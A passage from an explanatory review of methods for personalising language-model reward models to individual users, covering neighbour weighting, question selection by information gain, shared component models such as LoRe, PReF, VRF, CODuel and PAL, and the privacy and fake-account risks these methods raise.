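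Zollo and colleagues drew each user's weights at random from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates sets of non-negative numbers that add up to 1. A setting called α controls how evenly each user's weight is spread across the reward models. When α is very small, nearly all of a user's weight falls on one model. When α is large, every user weights the models almost equally, so users have similar tastes. The main experiments set α to 0.05. At that value, the sum of a user's squared weights averages 0.70, about the same as for a user who puts 0.82 on one reward model and 0.18 on another.

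The simulated users often disagreed. One reply won a majority of their votes on only about half of the prompts, compared with nearly 90% when the researchers simulated users by giving a reward model written descriptions of people. Zollo and colleagues do not claim that their simulated users closely resemble real people. A simulated user always prefers the reply with the highest weighted score, whereas real people often contradict their earlier choices.

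For the similarity test, the researchers created 1,000 new users and a database of 10,000 earlier ones. Each new user had given feedback on five random prompts, and each earlier user on 50. The feedback on each prompt was the user's favourite and least favourite of the eight replies. The system represented each user by a vector and found the 20 earlier users whose vectors had the highest cosine similarity to the new user's. It then searched those 20 users' feedback for the three prompts most like the new user's current prompt. It put their favourite replies to those prompts into the instructions of a small language model, Llama 3 8B, as examples to imitate. The new user's own weighted reward model then scored the small model's reply.

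Zollo and colleagues tried building the user vectors from the favourite replies alone, the least favourite replies alone, and the difference between the two. The difference worked best, probably because both replies to a prompt are about the same subject, so subtracting one from the other removes the subject and leaves the qualities that distinguish them. With these vectors, using examples from similar users produced better replies than using the new user's own five pieces of feedback, but the researchers describe the gain as small.

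That small gain may not come entirely from similar tastes. The 20 neighbours had given feedback on up to 1,000 prompts between them, so the system could find examples much closer to the current prompt than any of the new user's five. In a separate experiment, the small model's replies improved even when the researchers gave it replies the user had disliked and labelled them as liked. All eight models that wrote the examples were stronger than the small model, so imitating any of them helped. Borrowing examples from 20 randomly chosen users would show how much of the gain comes from similar tastes and how much from relevant, well-written examples.

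The modest result is also notable because similar users should be easy to find in this simulation. Most simulated users depend mainly on one of ten reward models, so about a thousand of the 10,000 users in the database should share the new user's main model. Five comparisons may be too few to identify that group, or the small model may be unable to infer a person's tastes from three examples. Scoring replies with the neighbours' reward models, as in the formula at the start of this section, would avoid the second problem.

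### Choosing questions by expected information gain

PersonalLLM's new users gave feedback on random prompts. A system can learn more from the same number of answers by choosing its questions. With Bayesian weights, a good question is one whose answer is likely to narrow down which earlier users the new user resembles. The usual measure of the remaining uncertainty is the entropy of the weights:

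H(s) = −Σ_v s(u,v) · log₂ s(u,v)

Entropy is 0 when one user has all the weight and highest when all users have the same weight. For three equally weighted users, it is 1.58 bits. A question's expected information gain is the current entropy minus the average entropy after the answer, with each possible answer weighted by its probability. The system computes this for every available question, asks the one with the highest value, updates the weights and repeats.

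In the example with Ana, Ben and Chloe, the expected information gain at the start is 0.27 bits for the first question and 0.13 for the second, so the system would ask them in that order. The first is more useful because Ana would very probably give one answer and Chloe the other. A question has zero gain if all three would give the same answer with probability 0.9, or if each would answer by coin toss, because neither answer would change their relative weights. Gain is therefore high for questions that earlier users would reliably answer differently, and low for those on which their answers differ only by chance.

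Pennock and colleagues proposed a related calculation that also accounts for the burden of each question, because long questionnaires frustrate users. The system would stop asking once the burden of another question outweighed the expected improvement in its predictions. Expected information gain accounts for neither burden nor usefulness, so a system that relies on it may choose a question that separates earlier users very well but will hardly ever affect the replies this user receives.

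### A test with generated interfaces

Peng, Bigham and Wu (2026), in *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*, combined Bayesian weights with this way of choosing questions. A language model writes the code for two app screens, and their system predicts which one a person will prefer. The method of weighting earlier users is the same as for text replies.

Twenty people with some experience of interface design took part. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro produced four versions of a screen for each of 100 descriptions, which gives six pairs per description and 600 in total. Every participant judged all 600 pairs on a four-point scale, from "A much better" to "B much better", which took each of them between two and a half and four hours.

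On average, two participants agreed on the better screen 62% of the time (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.25). To find out why they disagreed, the researchers asked participants to explain their choices on the 106 most divisive pairs, and 13 did. They often mentioned the same features but wanted different things, such as light or dark colours, or a simple or a complete screen. They kept 93% of their original choices, compared with 68% self-agreement in the memory study described earlier, but they could see their first answers, so the higher figure is weaker evidence of stable preferences.

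The system asks a new user up to eight questions, chosen by expected information gain, and updates the weights after each answer. It also flattens the weights with a temperature of 2, which normally means the square-root correction described above. To predict a choice between two new screens, it finds the 100 most visually similar pairs that earlier users have judged. Let c_{v,j} be earlier user v's judgement of pair j, coded as −2, −1, 1 or 2, and let w_j be the weight for the similarity of that pair to the new one. The prediction depends on the sign of

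Σ_j w_j Σ_v s(u,v) · c_{v,j} = Σ_v s(u,v) · [Σ_j w_j · c_{v,j}]

The right-hand side has the same form as the neighbour formula. The part in square brackets estimates how much earlier user v would prefer one new screen to the other, based on how v judged similar screens. It replaces a reward difference, so no user needs their own reward model.

Peng and colleagues tested the system by treating each of the 20 participants in turn as the new user and the other 19 as earlier users. Its predictions were 61.12% accurate before the new user answered any questions, when all earlier users had equal weight, and 62.05% accurate after eight answers. The shared data therefore improved accuracy by 11.12 percentage points over random guessing, while the new user's answers added only 0.93. Across the 2,400 test pairs, 120 per person, those answers led to about 22 more correct predictions.

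The full method still did better than the alternatives after the same eight answers. The best alternative, which describes each user by a vector of weights on shared visual factors, reached 59.80%. Adjusting the parameters of an existing screen-scoring model for each user reached about 59%, and asking GPT-5.2 to infer the user's tastes from the eight answers reached 57% to 58%. But the system beat them all even when it weighted earlier users equally, so its lead mainly shows that those users' judgements are useful. The comparison also doesn't measure the benefit of choosing questions by expected information gain, because every method received the answers to the same questions.

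Better personal weights might not have raised accuracy much. Participants' choices matched the majority choice on about 70% of judgements, a figure calculated from the match rates Peng and colleagues report for strong and weak preferences. It is slightly too high if each person's own vote counted towards the majority. A system that always picked the majority's favourite would therefore have scored well above 62%. Much of the error must have come from estimating what people would think of unfamiliar screens. With only 19 earlier users, many participants may also have had no close match.

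Peng and colleagues then tried the system on 12 new people. Each wrote a statement of their tastes and answered eight questions. For each of 20 new screen descriptions, GPT-5.2 used the person's statement to generate 16 candidate screens. The system chose one of the 16, and GPT-5.2 also chose one based on the statement. Participants compared these two screens with a third, generated from their statement without any selection, and a fourth, generated without any information about them. They did not know which method had produced which screen.

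The system's screens won 60% of their comparisons, against 51% for screens chosen by GPT-5.2, 48% for unselected screens and 41% for screens generated without information about the user. This is better evidence than a small gain in accuracy, because people judged screens made for them. But no one received screens chosen with equal weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of personalisation. The system may have won because 12,000 human judgements are a better guide to interface design in general than GPT-5.2 is, rather than because it had learned what each person liked.

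The method also benefited from the study's design, in which all 20 earlier users judged the same pairs, so the researchers had everyone's answer to every possible question. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that in practice users will see different prompts and candidates, and their feedback may hardly overlap. Developers could still write a small set of standard questions and pay a few hundred people to answer them all, which fits the earlier case for collecting many comparisons from a smaller group.

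### Private views and invented users

Using other people's feedback creates a privacy risk, because a reply that depends heavily on one earlier user can reveal that person's preferences. Someone who knows how a colleague answered sixteen of the assistant's questions could open a new account and give the same answers. If people chose at random between two answers to each question, only about one in 65,000 would match all sixteen, so in a database of 10,000 the colleague would probably be the only exact match and would get most of the weight. The intruder could then ask for advice on religion or abortion and see which kind of reply the system chose. Real answers are not random, so more people would match, but someone with unusual tastes would be easier to single out.

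Copying neighbours' feedback into the language model's instructions carries an even more direct risk, because the model might repeat a private prompt word for word. Zollo and colleagues note that privacy may make it impossible to use other people's queries this way in fields such as medicine.

Developers can reduce the risk by requiring a minimum number of neighbours and capping each person's weight. In the neighbour formula, changing one person's reward for a reply by 1 changes the new user's estimated reward by that person's weight. A cap of 0.05 limits this change to 0.05, compared with 0.72 for Ana in the example. Adding a little random noise to the final scores would hide a change of 0.05 more easily than one of 0.72. However, a cap limits personalisation, especially for people with unusual tastes, who may have only one or two good matches.

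Someone could also manipulate the method by inventing users. A company that wants the assistant to recommend its product could create accounts that give ordinary answers to ordinary questions, so that they resemble many real people, but strongly favour replies that mention the product. Suppose a fourth account joins Ana, Ben and Chloe. It would have given the new user's two answers with the same probabilities as Ana, but on the new pair it has a reward difference of +3 in favour of reply A. After two answers it has a weight of 0.42, and the weighted difference moves from −0.26 to +1.10, so this one account switches the system's choice to reply A.

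Capping each account's weight does little against someone who can open hundreds of accounts. It helps somewhat to limit how extreme any one person's reward can be and to count only accounts with a long history of normal use. Developers could also look for groups of accounts that give nearly identical answers and limit each group's total weight. But members of a close-knit religious or political community may also answer alike, and reducing their weight would make the assistant worse for new users who share their views.

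Uneven recruitment can distort the weights. Giving every earlier user the same starting weight assumes that they are a fair sample of the people who will use the assistant. If 80% of them are crowdworkers from one country, those crowdworkers start with 80% of the weight, and a few answers from a new user may not be enough to shift it. Developers can correct for this by giving people from under-represented groups a higher starting weight, as pollsters do with survey responses, but this requires personal information that many earlier users may prefer not to disclose.

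## Learning shared reward models and each user's weights

Neighbour methods keep every earlier user's choices and search them whenever someone new arrives. Developers can instead condense those choices into a few component reward models, which all users share, and describe each person by how much each component counts for them. User u's reward for reply y to prompt x is then a weighted sum:

r_u(x,y) = Σ_k w_uk · φ_k(x,y)

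Here φ_k(x,y) is component k's score for the reply, and w_uk is user u's weight on that component. One component might measure brevity and another formality. The model learns the components from the training data, as latent factor models do in recommender systems.

Developers first train the components and the earlier users' weights together on those users' comparisons. They then freeze the components and, for each new user, fit only the weights, which may be two numbers or a few dozen.

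### Fitting a new user's weights

Let d_k be the first reply's score on component k minus the second's. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the user prefers the first reply with probability σ(Σ_k w_uk · d_k). When the components are frozen, these differences are known, so the weights can be found by logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. The loss has no local minima other than the global one, which makes the fit fast and reliable.

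Gradient descent fits the weights in small steps. After a comparison, it changes each weight as follows:

new w_uk = w_uk + η · (z − p) · d_k

Here z is 1 if the user picked the first reply and 0 otherwise, p is the probability the model gave to the first reply, and η is the step size.

Suppose a new user starts with weights of (0.5, 0.5) on brevity and formality. The first of two replies scores 2 points higher on brevity and 1 point lower on formality, so the differences are (2, −1). The weighted difference is 0.5, and the model gives the first reply a 62% chance of being chosen. The user picks the second. With a step size of 0.5, the change in the weights is 0.5 × (0 − 0.62) × (2, −1), or about (−0.62, +0.31). The new weights are about (−0.12, 0.81), and the model now gives the first reply a 26% chance.

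The brevity weight moved twice as far as the formality weight because the replies differed twice as much in brevity. The step splits the correction between the two weights, but one answer is not enough to tell whether the user dislikes short replies or likes formal ones. That requires more comparisons.

### Neighbour weights and negative weights

The component model and the neighbour formula are closely related. If each earlier user v has weights w_vk on the same components, the neighbour mixture becomes

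Σ_v s(u,v) · r_v(x,y) = Σ_k [Σ_v s(u,v) · w_vk] · φ_k(x,y)

The part in square brackets is the new user's weight on component k. Mixing neighbours' rewards is therefore the same as giving the new user the weighted average of the neighbours' weights, w_u = Σ_v s(u,v) · w_v. (This doesn't hold if developers average the neighbours' probabilities instead of their rewards.)

An average of the neighbours' weights always lies within the region those weights enclose. Suppose three earlier users have weights of (0.9, 0.1), (0.6, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.5). With neighbour weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the new user gets (0.73, 0.27). Non-negative neighbour weights can't take the brevity weight below 0.5. For the comparison above, the mixture does best by copying the third user, but it still gives the first reply a probability of 62%. Fitting the new user's weights directly has no such limit, so it can represent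 someone who differs from all earlier users, provided the components measure what that person cares about.

Some component models restrict the weights similarly, requiring them to be non-negative and add up to 1. Each component then acts like an imaginary neighbour who cares only about that component. In the example, the most extreme weights this rule allows are (0, 1), which give the first reply a 27% chance of being preferred. If the first reply scores higher on both components, the model must predict that every user will probably prefer it.

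Allowing negative weights removes this restriction, because one brevity component can serve both people who like short replies and people who dislike them. With non-negative weights, the model needs a second component that rewards length, so 13 qualities that each user may like or dislike would require 26 components instead of 13. But negative weights allow worse mistakes. If a component measures factual accuracy, a few careless answers from a user could give it a negative weight, and the assistant would start to favour wrong replies. Developers could keep the weights on such components positive and leave the others free.

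### Training the components

In the first stage, each comparison updates both the user's weights and the components. A component changes in proportion to the user's weight on it. If a user with weights of (0.9, 0.1) makes an unexpected choice, the first component changes nine times as much as the second. Each component therefore comes to reflect the shared preferences of the users who weight it heavily.

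Fitting the reward models and the weights together is harder than fitting the weights alone, because the loss has many local minima. If two reward models start out identical and every user weights them equally, each comparison updates both in the same way, so they stay identical. Starting from random values avoids this, but the result then depends on which values were drawn.

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* describes a more stable procedure, part of its PReF method. The researchers arrange the choices in a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of replies. They apply singular value decomposition, a standard technique for finding the few patterns that best reproduce a table, and use those patterns as the starting values for the fit. When they started from random values instead, results varied much more between training runs, especially for new users.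 But the procedure requires many users to have judged the same pairs, which is rare in existing datasets.

Different sets of components can also produce the same rewards. For example, weights of 0.7 on brevity and 0.1 on formality give a user exactly the same rewards as weights of 0.4 on "brevity plus formality" and 0.3 on "brevity minus formality", so developers can't tell from the comparisons which pair is right. Multiplying all the weights by ten and dividing the components by ten also leaves the rewards unchanged. PReF limits this problem by penalising large user weights, but a learned component still may not match a trait that people really have.

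### LoRe, PReF and reward features

Three groups proposed this model at about the same time: Bose and colleagues with LoRe, Shenfeld and colleagues with PReF, and Barreto and colleagues at Google DeepMind with reward features. All three methods freeze the components before fitting a new user's weights. They differ in how much of the reward model they train and which weights they allow.

| | LoRe | PReF | Reward features |
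|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on everyone's comparisons | one linear layer on top of frozen embeddings | a small language model with a linear final layer | a whole language model with 2 billion parameters |
| User weights | non-negative, adding up to 1 | positive or negative, with a penalty on large values | positive or negative |
| Number of components | 2 to 50, chosen by validation | little gain beyond 6 | 32 in most comparisons |
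| Answers from each new user | about 4, 9 or 50, depending on the dataset | 5 to 40 | 10 to 50 |

LoRe has the fewest parameters to train. Its embeddings have 4,096 numbers, so each component adds 4,096 parameters plus one weight per user. With five components and PRISM's 643 training users, it has about 24,000 parameters. VPL, a rival method that turns a user's past choices into a vector and feeds it to the reward model, has about 2.4 million in the version Bose and colleagues tested. LoRe's training also averages the loss within each user before summing across users, so people who made many comparisons don't dominate.

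Bose and colleagues report that LoRe reaches 71.0% accuracy for new PRISM users, ten points above an average reward model. Cai and colleagues later failed to replicate this gain, measuring 63.1% for LoRe and 64.2% for the average model.

The PReF researchers created Attributes, a dataset in which a language model played 84 users, each with two of 14 traits, such as a preference for concise replies. With fewer than ten answers from a new user, PReF separated preferred from rejected replies 10–15% better than an average reward model. A separate reward model for each user needed about 25 times as much data to match it. GPT-4 examined the replies that scored highest and lowest on each component and described some components as "informal vs. formal" and "conciseness vs. elaborateness", which closely resemble traits the researchers had built in.

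They also compared PReF with VPL and PAL on Attributes. After 5, 10 and 20 answers, PReF scored 77%, 83% and 85%, and VPL scored 78%, 80% and 80%. PAL, which represents users as mixtures of prototypes, reached at most 61%. It is unclear what these figures measure, because the text describes them as accuracy at ranking replies and the table's caption describes them as win rates. Either way, PReF improved between 10 and 20 answers, while VPL stayed at 80%.

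PReF's results on PRISM are partly synthetic. To get enough judgements of the same replies, the researchers had language models play the participants and generate 50 preferences for each prompt. In comparisons judged by a language model, replies optimised with PReF beat unpersonalised ones 76.7% of the time after five answers and 80.2% after ten. Replies based on the participants' own written instructions won 61.9% of the time.

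*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* also includes a small test in which 28 volunteers each compared 30 pairs of replies. The first 15 choices set each volunteer's weights on the components learned from Attributes. In the other 15, volunteers chose between a standard GPT-4o reply and a version of it adapted to their weights, without knowing that the purpose had changed. The adapted replies won 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%). This shows that components learned from simulated users can be useful for real ones. But no volunteer saw replies adapted to someone else's weights or to the average user's, so some of the gain may come from changes that nearly everyone would have liked.

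Barreto and colleagues tested reward features on simulated raters whose tastes they knew exactly. They defined 13 measurable qualities of a reply, such as its length, its number of adverbs and how many of its words were synonyms of words in the prompt. Each rater liked or disliked each quality, so there were 2¹³ (8,192) possible raters. They trained the model only on the raters' choices, so it had to learn its own components.

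The researchers could also adjust how much the raters disagreed. When nearly all raters liked the same qualities, an average reward model did well. Its accuracy fell as the raters' tastes diverged, while a model with at least 32 components lost almost nothing. In a test with 500 new raters who each gave ten answers, reward features predicted about 70% of choices. The other methods did much worse:

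- Retraining the final layer of the average reward model for each rater gave no improvement over the average model.
- Personalising a more complex network, based on a design by Park and colleagues, gave poor results, probably because it had too many parameters to fit from ten answers.
- Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, which saw the ten answers in their instructions, did no better than guessing.

Barreto and colleagues conclude from the first result that features learned without regard to who made each choice miss how people's preferences differ. That is plausible, but the final layer also has far more parameters than the 32 weights of the reward-feature model, so ten answers may have been too few to fit it. The failure of the two language models is not very surprising, because a taste for adverbs or synonyms is hard to infer from ten examples and few real users have one. On a separate task, which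 tested only raters from the training data, reward features and VPL performed almost equally well (61.6% and 61.5%).

For a more realistic test, the researchers used existing reward models as raters, eight for UltraFeedback and ten for PersonalLLM. They treated each in turn as a new user who had given 50 answers, and kept only the comparisons on which at least three raters disagreed with the majority. Reward features matched or beat the average model in most cases. Each rater reflects the average taste of many people, so the test probably understates how much individuals differ. Keeping only comparisons with this much disagreement has the opposite effect, because personalisation can help most on those.

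### Fitting from very few answers

Logistic regression overfits when a user has answered only one or two questions. In the earlier example, the gradient step took the first reply's probability from 62% to 26%. Another step on the same answer would take it to 15%, and further steps would move it towards zero, because without any restriction, the weights that best fit a single answer are infinitely large.

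PReF prevents this by subtracting a penalty on large weights, (β/2) · Σ_k w_uk², from the quantity that the fit maximises. A smaller β lets each answer change the weights more. With β = 1, the best weights after the one answer are about (−0.47, 0.24), which give the first reply a 24% chance of being preferred. With β = 0.1, they are about (−1.13, 0.56), which lower that chance to 6%.

The penalty also pulls the weights towards zero, which is a poor default. A user who has answered nothing gets zero weights, so every reply gets the same reward. An average reward model would at least score correct replies above wrong ones. A better default would use what earlier users have in common, and several of the methods below learn such a default from the data.

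Choosing informative questions also helps. PReF chooses each new question by looking for the pair of replies on which its prediction is least certain. It keeps a matrix, H, that records how much the answers so far have revealed:

H = Σ_j p_j · (1 − p_j) · d_j · d_jᵀ + β · I

The sum runs over the questions already answered. Here d_j is the column of component differences for question j, p_j is the model's probability for the first reply, and I is the identity matrix. The uncertainty about a new pair with differences d is proportional to √(dᵀ · H⁻¹ · d).

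Suppose the user has answered only the question with differences (2, −1), the model now gives the first reply a 26% probability of being preferred, and β is 0.1. For pairs whose differences have a total length of 1, the uncertainty is 0.97 in the direction of (2, −1) and 3.16 in the direction of (1, 2). In the first question, the user had to trade brevity against formality, so the next one should test whether the user prefers a reply that scores higher on both. If weights had to be non-negative, this question would be nearly useless, because the model would already predict a preference for that reply.

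PReF then generates two replies whose scores differ in the chosen direction. In the researchers' test, 15 questions chosen this way performed as well as more than 40 random ones. Unlike the expected information gain method described earlier, this method doesn't need earlier users to have answered the same question, but it needs a language model that can write replies with the required scores.

### Learning where to start

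In Meta Reward Modeling, Cai and colleagues instead learn a shared set of starting weights from which a single gradient step should fit a new user well. To imitate fitting a new user during training, they take one step from these weights using 10% of each earlier user's comparisons, then measure the loss on the other 90%. They adjust both the starting weights and the components to reduce that loss.

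In the earlier example, suppose the learned starting weights were (0.2, 0.8) instead of (0.5, 0.5). The model would give the first reply a probability of 40% before the user answered. After the same answer, with the same step size, the weights would be about (−0.20, 1.00) and the probability would be 20%. A good starting point improves the first prediction and leaves less for the user's answers to correct.

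Their training also gives more influence to users whom the model fits badly. It multiplies each user's loss L by σ((L − τ)/γ), where τ is a threshold, set here at the middle of the batch's losses, and γ controls how sharply the multiplier changes with the loss. For two users with losses of 1.2 and 0.6, a threshold of 0.9 and γ = 0.5, the multipliers are 0.65 and 0.35, so the first user's loss counts nearly twice as much. This makes sense if that user has unusual tastes, but someone who answers at random also has a high loss, and the method doesn't distinguish between them.

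The table shows held-out accuracy for new users, averaged over 20 random divisions of the users. For the Reddit TL;DR column, each training user contributed 100 comparisons and each new user 50.

| Method | PRISM | Reddit TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward model | 64.2% | 67.8% |
| LoRe | 63.1% | 68.6% |
| PAL | 61.4% | 65.9% |
| VPL | 64.0% | 67.7% |
| SynthesizeMe (written user descriptions, fine-tuned) | 64.5% | 68.0% |
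| Meta Reward Modeling, older embeddings | 64.9% | 69.0% |
| Meta Reward Modeling, newer embeddings | 65.2% | 69.6% |

Most of the other methods used the older embeddings, so the fairest comparison is with the second-to-last row. In that row, Meta Reward Modeling beats the average reward model by 0.7 points on PRISM and 1.2 on Reddit TL;DR. The newer embeddings add another 0.3 and 0.6 points, but these gains are not due to personalisation.

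Without the learned starting weights, accuracy for new users on PRISM fell from 64.9% to 63.1%, below the average model. Without the emphasis on hard-to-fit users, it fell to 64.5%. Using two components instead of one helped slightly, and adding more made no clear difference. With a single component, a user's weight can only stretch, shrink or reverse one shared ranking, so the small benefit of a second suggests that the model learned little from PRISM about how users' tastes differ.

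The emphasis on hard-to-fit users also had a small effect on those users. Among the 10% of new users for whom the model was least accurate, average accuracy rose from 37.2% to 37.9%. These averages are far below 50% largely because the worst users were picked after the test. If the model were 65% accurate for everyone and each person had 15 test comparisons, the worst 10% would still average about 43% by chance.

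### Allowing for uncertainty

The methods so far give each user one set of weights, whether the user has given three answers or thirty. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* instead represents each user by a bell curve in a shared space of preferences. The centre of the curve is the best estimate of the user's tastes, and its width shows how uncertain that estimate is. The method (VRF) works in three steps.

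First, a neural network turns each of the user's comparisons into a curve, and VRF combines the curves, giving more influence to the narrower ones. Suppose one comparison puts the user at 1 with a variance of 1, and another puts them at 3 with a variance of 4. The combined estimate is 1.4, closer to the more certain estimate, and its variance is 0.8, lower than either of the original variances.

Next, VRF measures the distance between the user's curve and each component's curve. Closer components get more weight, and the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. The network has learned from all earlier users how choices relate to tastes, so a new user's weights don't have to be fitted from scratch. Computing them takes 0.6 milliseconds per user, compared with 83 to 114 milliseconds for methods that fit weights by gradient descent. These times exclude computing the embeddings, which both approaches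 require.

Finally, VRF moves its predictions closer to 50% when the components disagree. It divides the weighted difference by √(1 + πv/8), where v is the variance of the component differences under the user's weights. For weights of (0.5, 0.5) and differences of (2, −1), the weighted difference is 0.5 and v is 2.25, so the probability of the first reply falls from 62% to 59%. This correction never changes which reply has the higher probability, but it reduces the effect of ambiguous comparisons on training. It treats a user whose tastes are unknown the same as one who firmly wants an even balance of brevity and formality, because both have the same weights.

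The researchers built every method in the test, including VRF, on a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B. The table shows accuracy for new users. The PersonalLLM column shows results for the most varied simulated users. For the Reddit TL;DR column, each training user contributed 150 comparisons.

| Method | PersonalLLM | Reddit TL;DR | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward model | 90.5% | 60.4% | 60.2% |
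| VPL | 86.9% | 56.7% | 58.8% |
| PAL | 89.3% | 60.6% | 60.8% |
| LoRe | 88.6% | 61.0% | 59.7% |
| VRF | 95.1% | 62.4% | 61.6% |

VRF beat the average reward model by 4.6 points for simulated users, but by only 2.0 and 1.4 for real ones. PReF's results on PersonalLLM show how important it is to estimate the weights well. It reached 94.4% for users in the training data but only 81.1% for new users, far below the average model. The drop evidently came from the weights it fitted for new users rather than from its components.

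Cai and colleagues' average reward model, built on a larger language model, reached 64.2% for new PRISM users, higher than any personalised method in this table. The studies divided the users differently, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, their average model scored 4.0 points higher than the one in this table, while personalisation improved VRF's score on PRISM by 1.4 points.

VRF was also better calibrated in most settings. A model is well calibrated if replies it gives a 70% chance of being preferred are preferred about 70% of the time. On PRISM, the typical gap between predicted and actual frequencies was 2.7 percentage points for VRF and 8.4 for the average reward model. But on Reddit TL;DR with 150 comparisons per training user, VRF's gap was slightly larger, at 12.2 points compared with 11.6 for the average reward model.

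### Learning from one user to the next

All of these methods assume that developers have collected comparisons before the first new user arrives. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026) study an assistant that starts with no data and learns as people use it. Their example is a maths tutor that can answer in six styles, such as rigorous proofs, worked examples or guiding questions. Students arrive one at a time and ask 24 questions each. For every question, the tutor shows answers in two styles and the student picks one.

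Their method, CODuel, also gives each student a set of weights, but developers choose most of what the weights apply to. Six weights represent how much the student likes each style, and a seventh represents how closely the student's choices follow another model's score for how well a style suits the question. After each session, CODuel updates a mixture of bell curves that describes the whole population's weights. Each curve represents a common pattern of preferences and how much people vary around it. The estimate for the next student starts from this mixture, and each answer the student gives shifts the estimate towards the patterns that best explain that answer. This resembles the Bayesian weighting of earlier users, but uses patterns instead of individuals.

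A student has to read both answers, so the researchers define regret as the total amount by which the two fall short of the best available answer. If the best answer is worth 1.0 and the tutor shows answers worth 0.8 and 0.5, the regret is 0.2 + 0.5, or 0.7. The tutor must show two different answers, so if the second-best is worth 0.8, a regret of 0.2 is unavoidable and the excess is 0.5. A method's score is the percentage of excess regret it removes compared with showing random pairs.

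The researchers tested CODuel on three groups of 350 students simulated by a language model. The first group was based on eight handwritten profiles, the second on combinations of traits such as tone and preferred length, and the third on such combinations with personal quirks added.

| Method | Eight profiles | Combined traits | Traits and quirks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same pair of styles for everyone | 5 | 17 | 22 |
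| CoLSTIM (learns each student separately) | 33 | 28 | 28 |
| COLDB (groups similar students) | 22 | 38 | 38 |
| HierTS (learns the population's average weights) | 23 | 37 | 38 |
| CODuel without data from earlier students | 30 | 27 | 28 |
| CODuel | 48 | 44 | 46 |
| Best fixed weights for each student, chosen with hindsight | 85 | 81 | 82 |

Earlier students' data helped in this simulation. CODuel's excess regret was 23% to 26% lower than that of the version that learned about each student separately. The advantage grew from about 15% among the first quarter of students to about 29% among the last quarter.

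A learned average is not always a good starting point. With the eight profiles, HierTS did worse than learning each student separately, probably because few students were close to the average. Puech and colleagues found that a single bell curve worked as well as the mixture if they also learned how widely students varied. In other tests, describing the population by one narrow curve raised excess regret by 9% to 30%. When students vary widely, a new student's own answers should quickly outweigh the starting estimate, but a method that learns only the average can't make that adjustment.

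CODuel also checks whether earlier students' data improves its predictions. For each completed session, it compares how well two models predicted the student's choices, one that used earlier students' data and one that used only that student's answers. It uses the earlier data only after at least eight sessions, and only while the model that includes it has been predicting better on average. In a simulated population whose members had nothing in common, using earlier users' data without this check raised excess regret by 13%. With the check, excess regret was within 1% of the level from learning each user separately.

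The only evidence from real people is a check on the simulation. Two of the researchers judged 204 comparisons as they thought the described student would. The language model's choices matched theirs 74% and 73% of the time, slightly more often than the two researchers' choices matched each other (69.6%). This supports using the model in place of a person imagining a student, but it doesn't show what actual students would choose. The method also assumes that each student's preferences stay fixed during a session and that the student population doesn't change, so a tutor that learned from one year's students might start the next year with outdated estimates of what students prefer.

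## Matching users to groups, prototypes and graphs

A component model gives each user several weights, and a few noisy answers may not be enough to fit them all. Developers need less information from a new user if they sort earlier users into groups with similar tastes, then work out which group, or blend of groups, suits the new user. Three yes-or-no answers are enough to choose one of eight groups if each answer rules out half the remaining groups. Real answers are less informative, but eight answers may identify a group when they can't determine six separate weights.

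Groups also make it possible to check every reward model before release. If a model has six components and each weight can take 11 values, there are about 1.8 million combinations to test, but with five groups there are only five reward models. Such checks matter because personalisation can introduce up to 20% safety misalignment, according to *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025).

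Matching users to groups helps less when they have already made thousands of comparisons, like the Reddit TL;DR labellers, because their own choices should predict their tastes better than other people's choices do.

### PAL and mixtures of prototypes

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, describe each user as a mixture of a few prototypes, which are typical preference patterns that the model learns from everyone's comparisons. In one version, a learned map f turns every reply into a point in space. Each user has an ideal point, and a reply's reward falls with its squared distance from that point:

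r_u(x,y) = −|f(x,y) − f(a_u)|², with a_u = Σ_k w_uk · p_k

Here p_k is prototype k, a_u is the user's ideal, and the weights w_uk are non-negative and add up to 1.

Suppose the map only measured length, in hundreds of words, and the model had learned one prototype at 0.5 and another at 2.5. A user with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 would have an ideal of 1.1, or 110 words. A 100-word reply would get a reward of −0.01 and a 200-word reply −0.81, so the shorter reply would score 0.80 higher.

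With a linear map like this one, PAL is a component model in which each component is one prototype's reward. The short prototype's reward is 2.0 higher for the 100-word reply, and the long prototype's reward is 2.0 higher for the 200-word reply, so the weighted difference is again 0.7 × 2.0 − 0.3 × 2.0 = 0.80.

In PAL's other version, a prototype's preferences can vary with the prompt, so the same prototype might favour short answers about code and long ones about history. The user's weights stay the same for every prompt. Both versions learn the map, the prototypes and the earlier users' weights together. For a new user, developers then fit only that user's weights, as with other component models.

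Chen and colleagues prove, for the linear case, that the number of comparisons each user must supply grows with the number of prototypes, not with the length of the embedding. However, this result requires the number of training users to grow with the square of the embedding's length. For an embedding of 1,000 numbers, that suggests roughly a million people, far more than in any of the datasets described earlier.

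The main test used a version of Reddit TL;DR with simulated choices, in which most users preferred longer summaries and a minority preferred shorter ones. Each new user gave ten answers. The rival method, P-DPO, trains a language model directly on comparisons, with separate parameters for each known user or cluster of known users.

| Method | Known users | New users |
|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 58.9% | 55.4% |
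| P-DPO, separate parameters for each user | 91.0% | 55.3% |
| P-DPO, five clusters | 91.1% | 54.6% |
| PAL, small network on frozen embeddings | 79.5% | 74.7% |
| PAL, whole model trained | 92.8% | 91.6% |

PAL's 36-point lead over P-DPO for new users is less impressive than it looks, because P-DPO treats all new users alike. The test also had only two opposed tastes, and the researchers gave PAL the same number of prototypes. The result shows that PAL can recover a simple division from ten answers, but not that people's tastes divide so simply.

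PAL beat the previous best model on Pick-a-Pic, a set of people's choices between generated images, using only one prototype and so no personalisation. Chen and colleagues suspect that strict instructions to raters had removed most of the disagreement. They then added red and blue filters to some images and simulated two groups of users, one that liked red and one that liked blue. At the strongest setting, PAL reached 95.2% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for a model that treated everyone alike.

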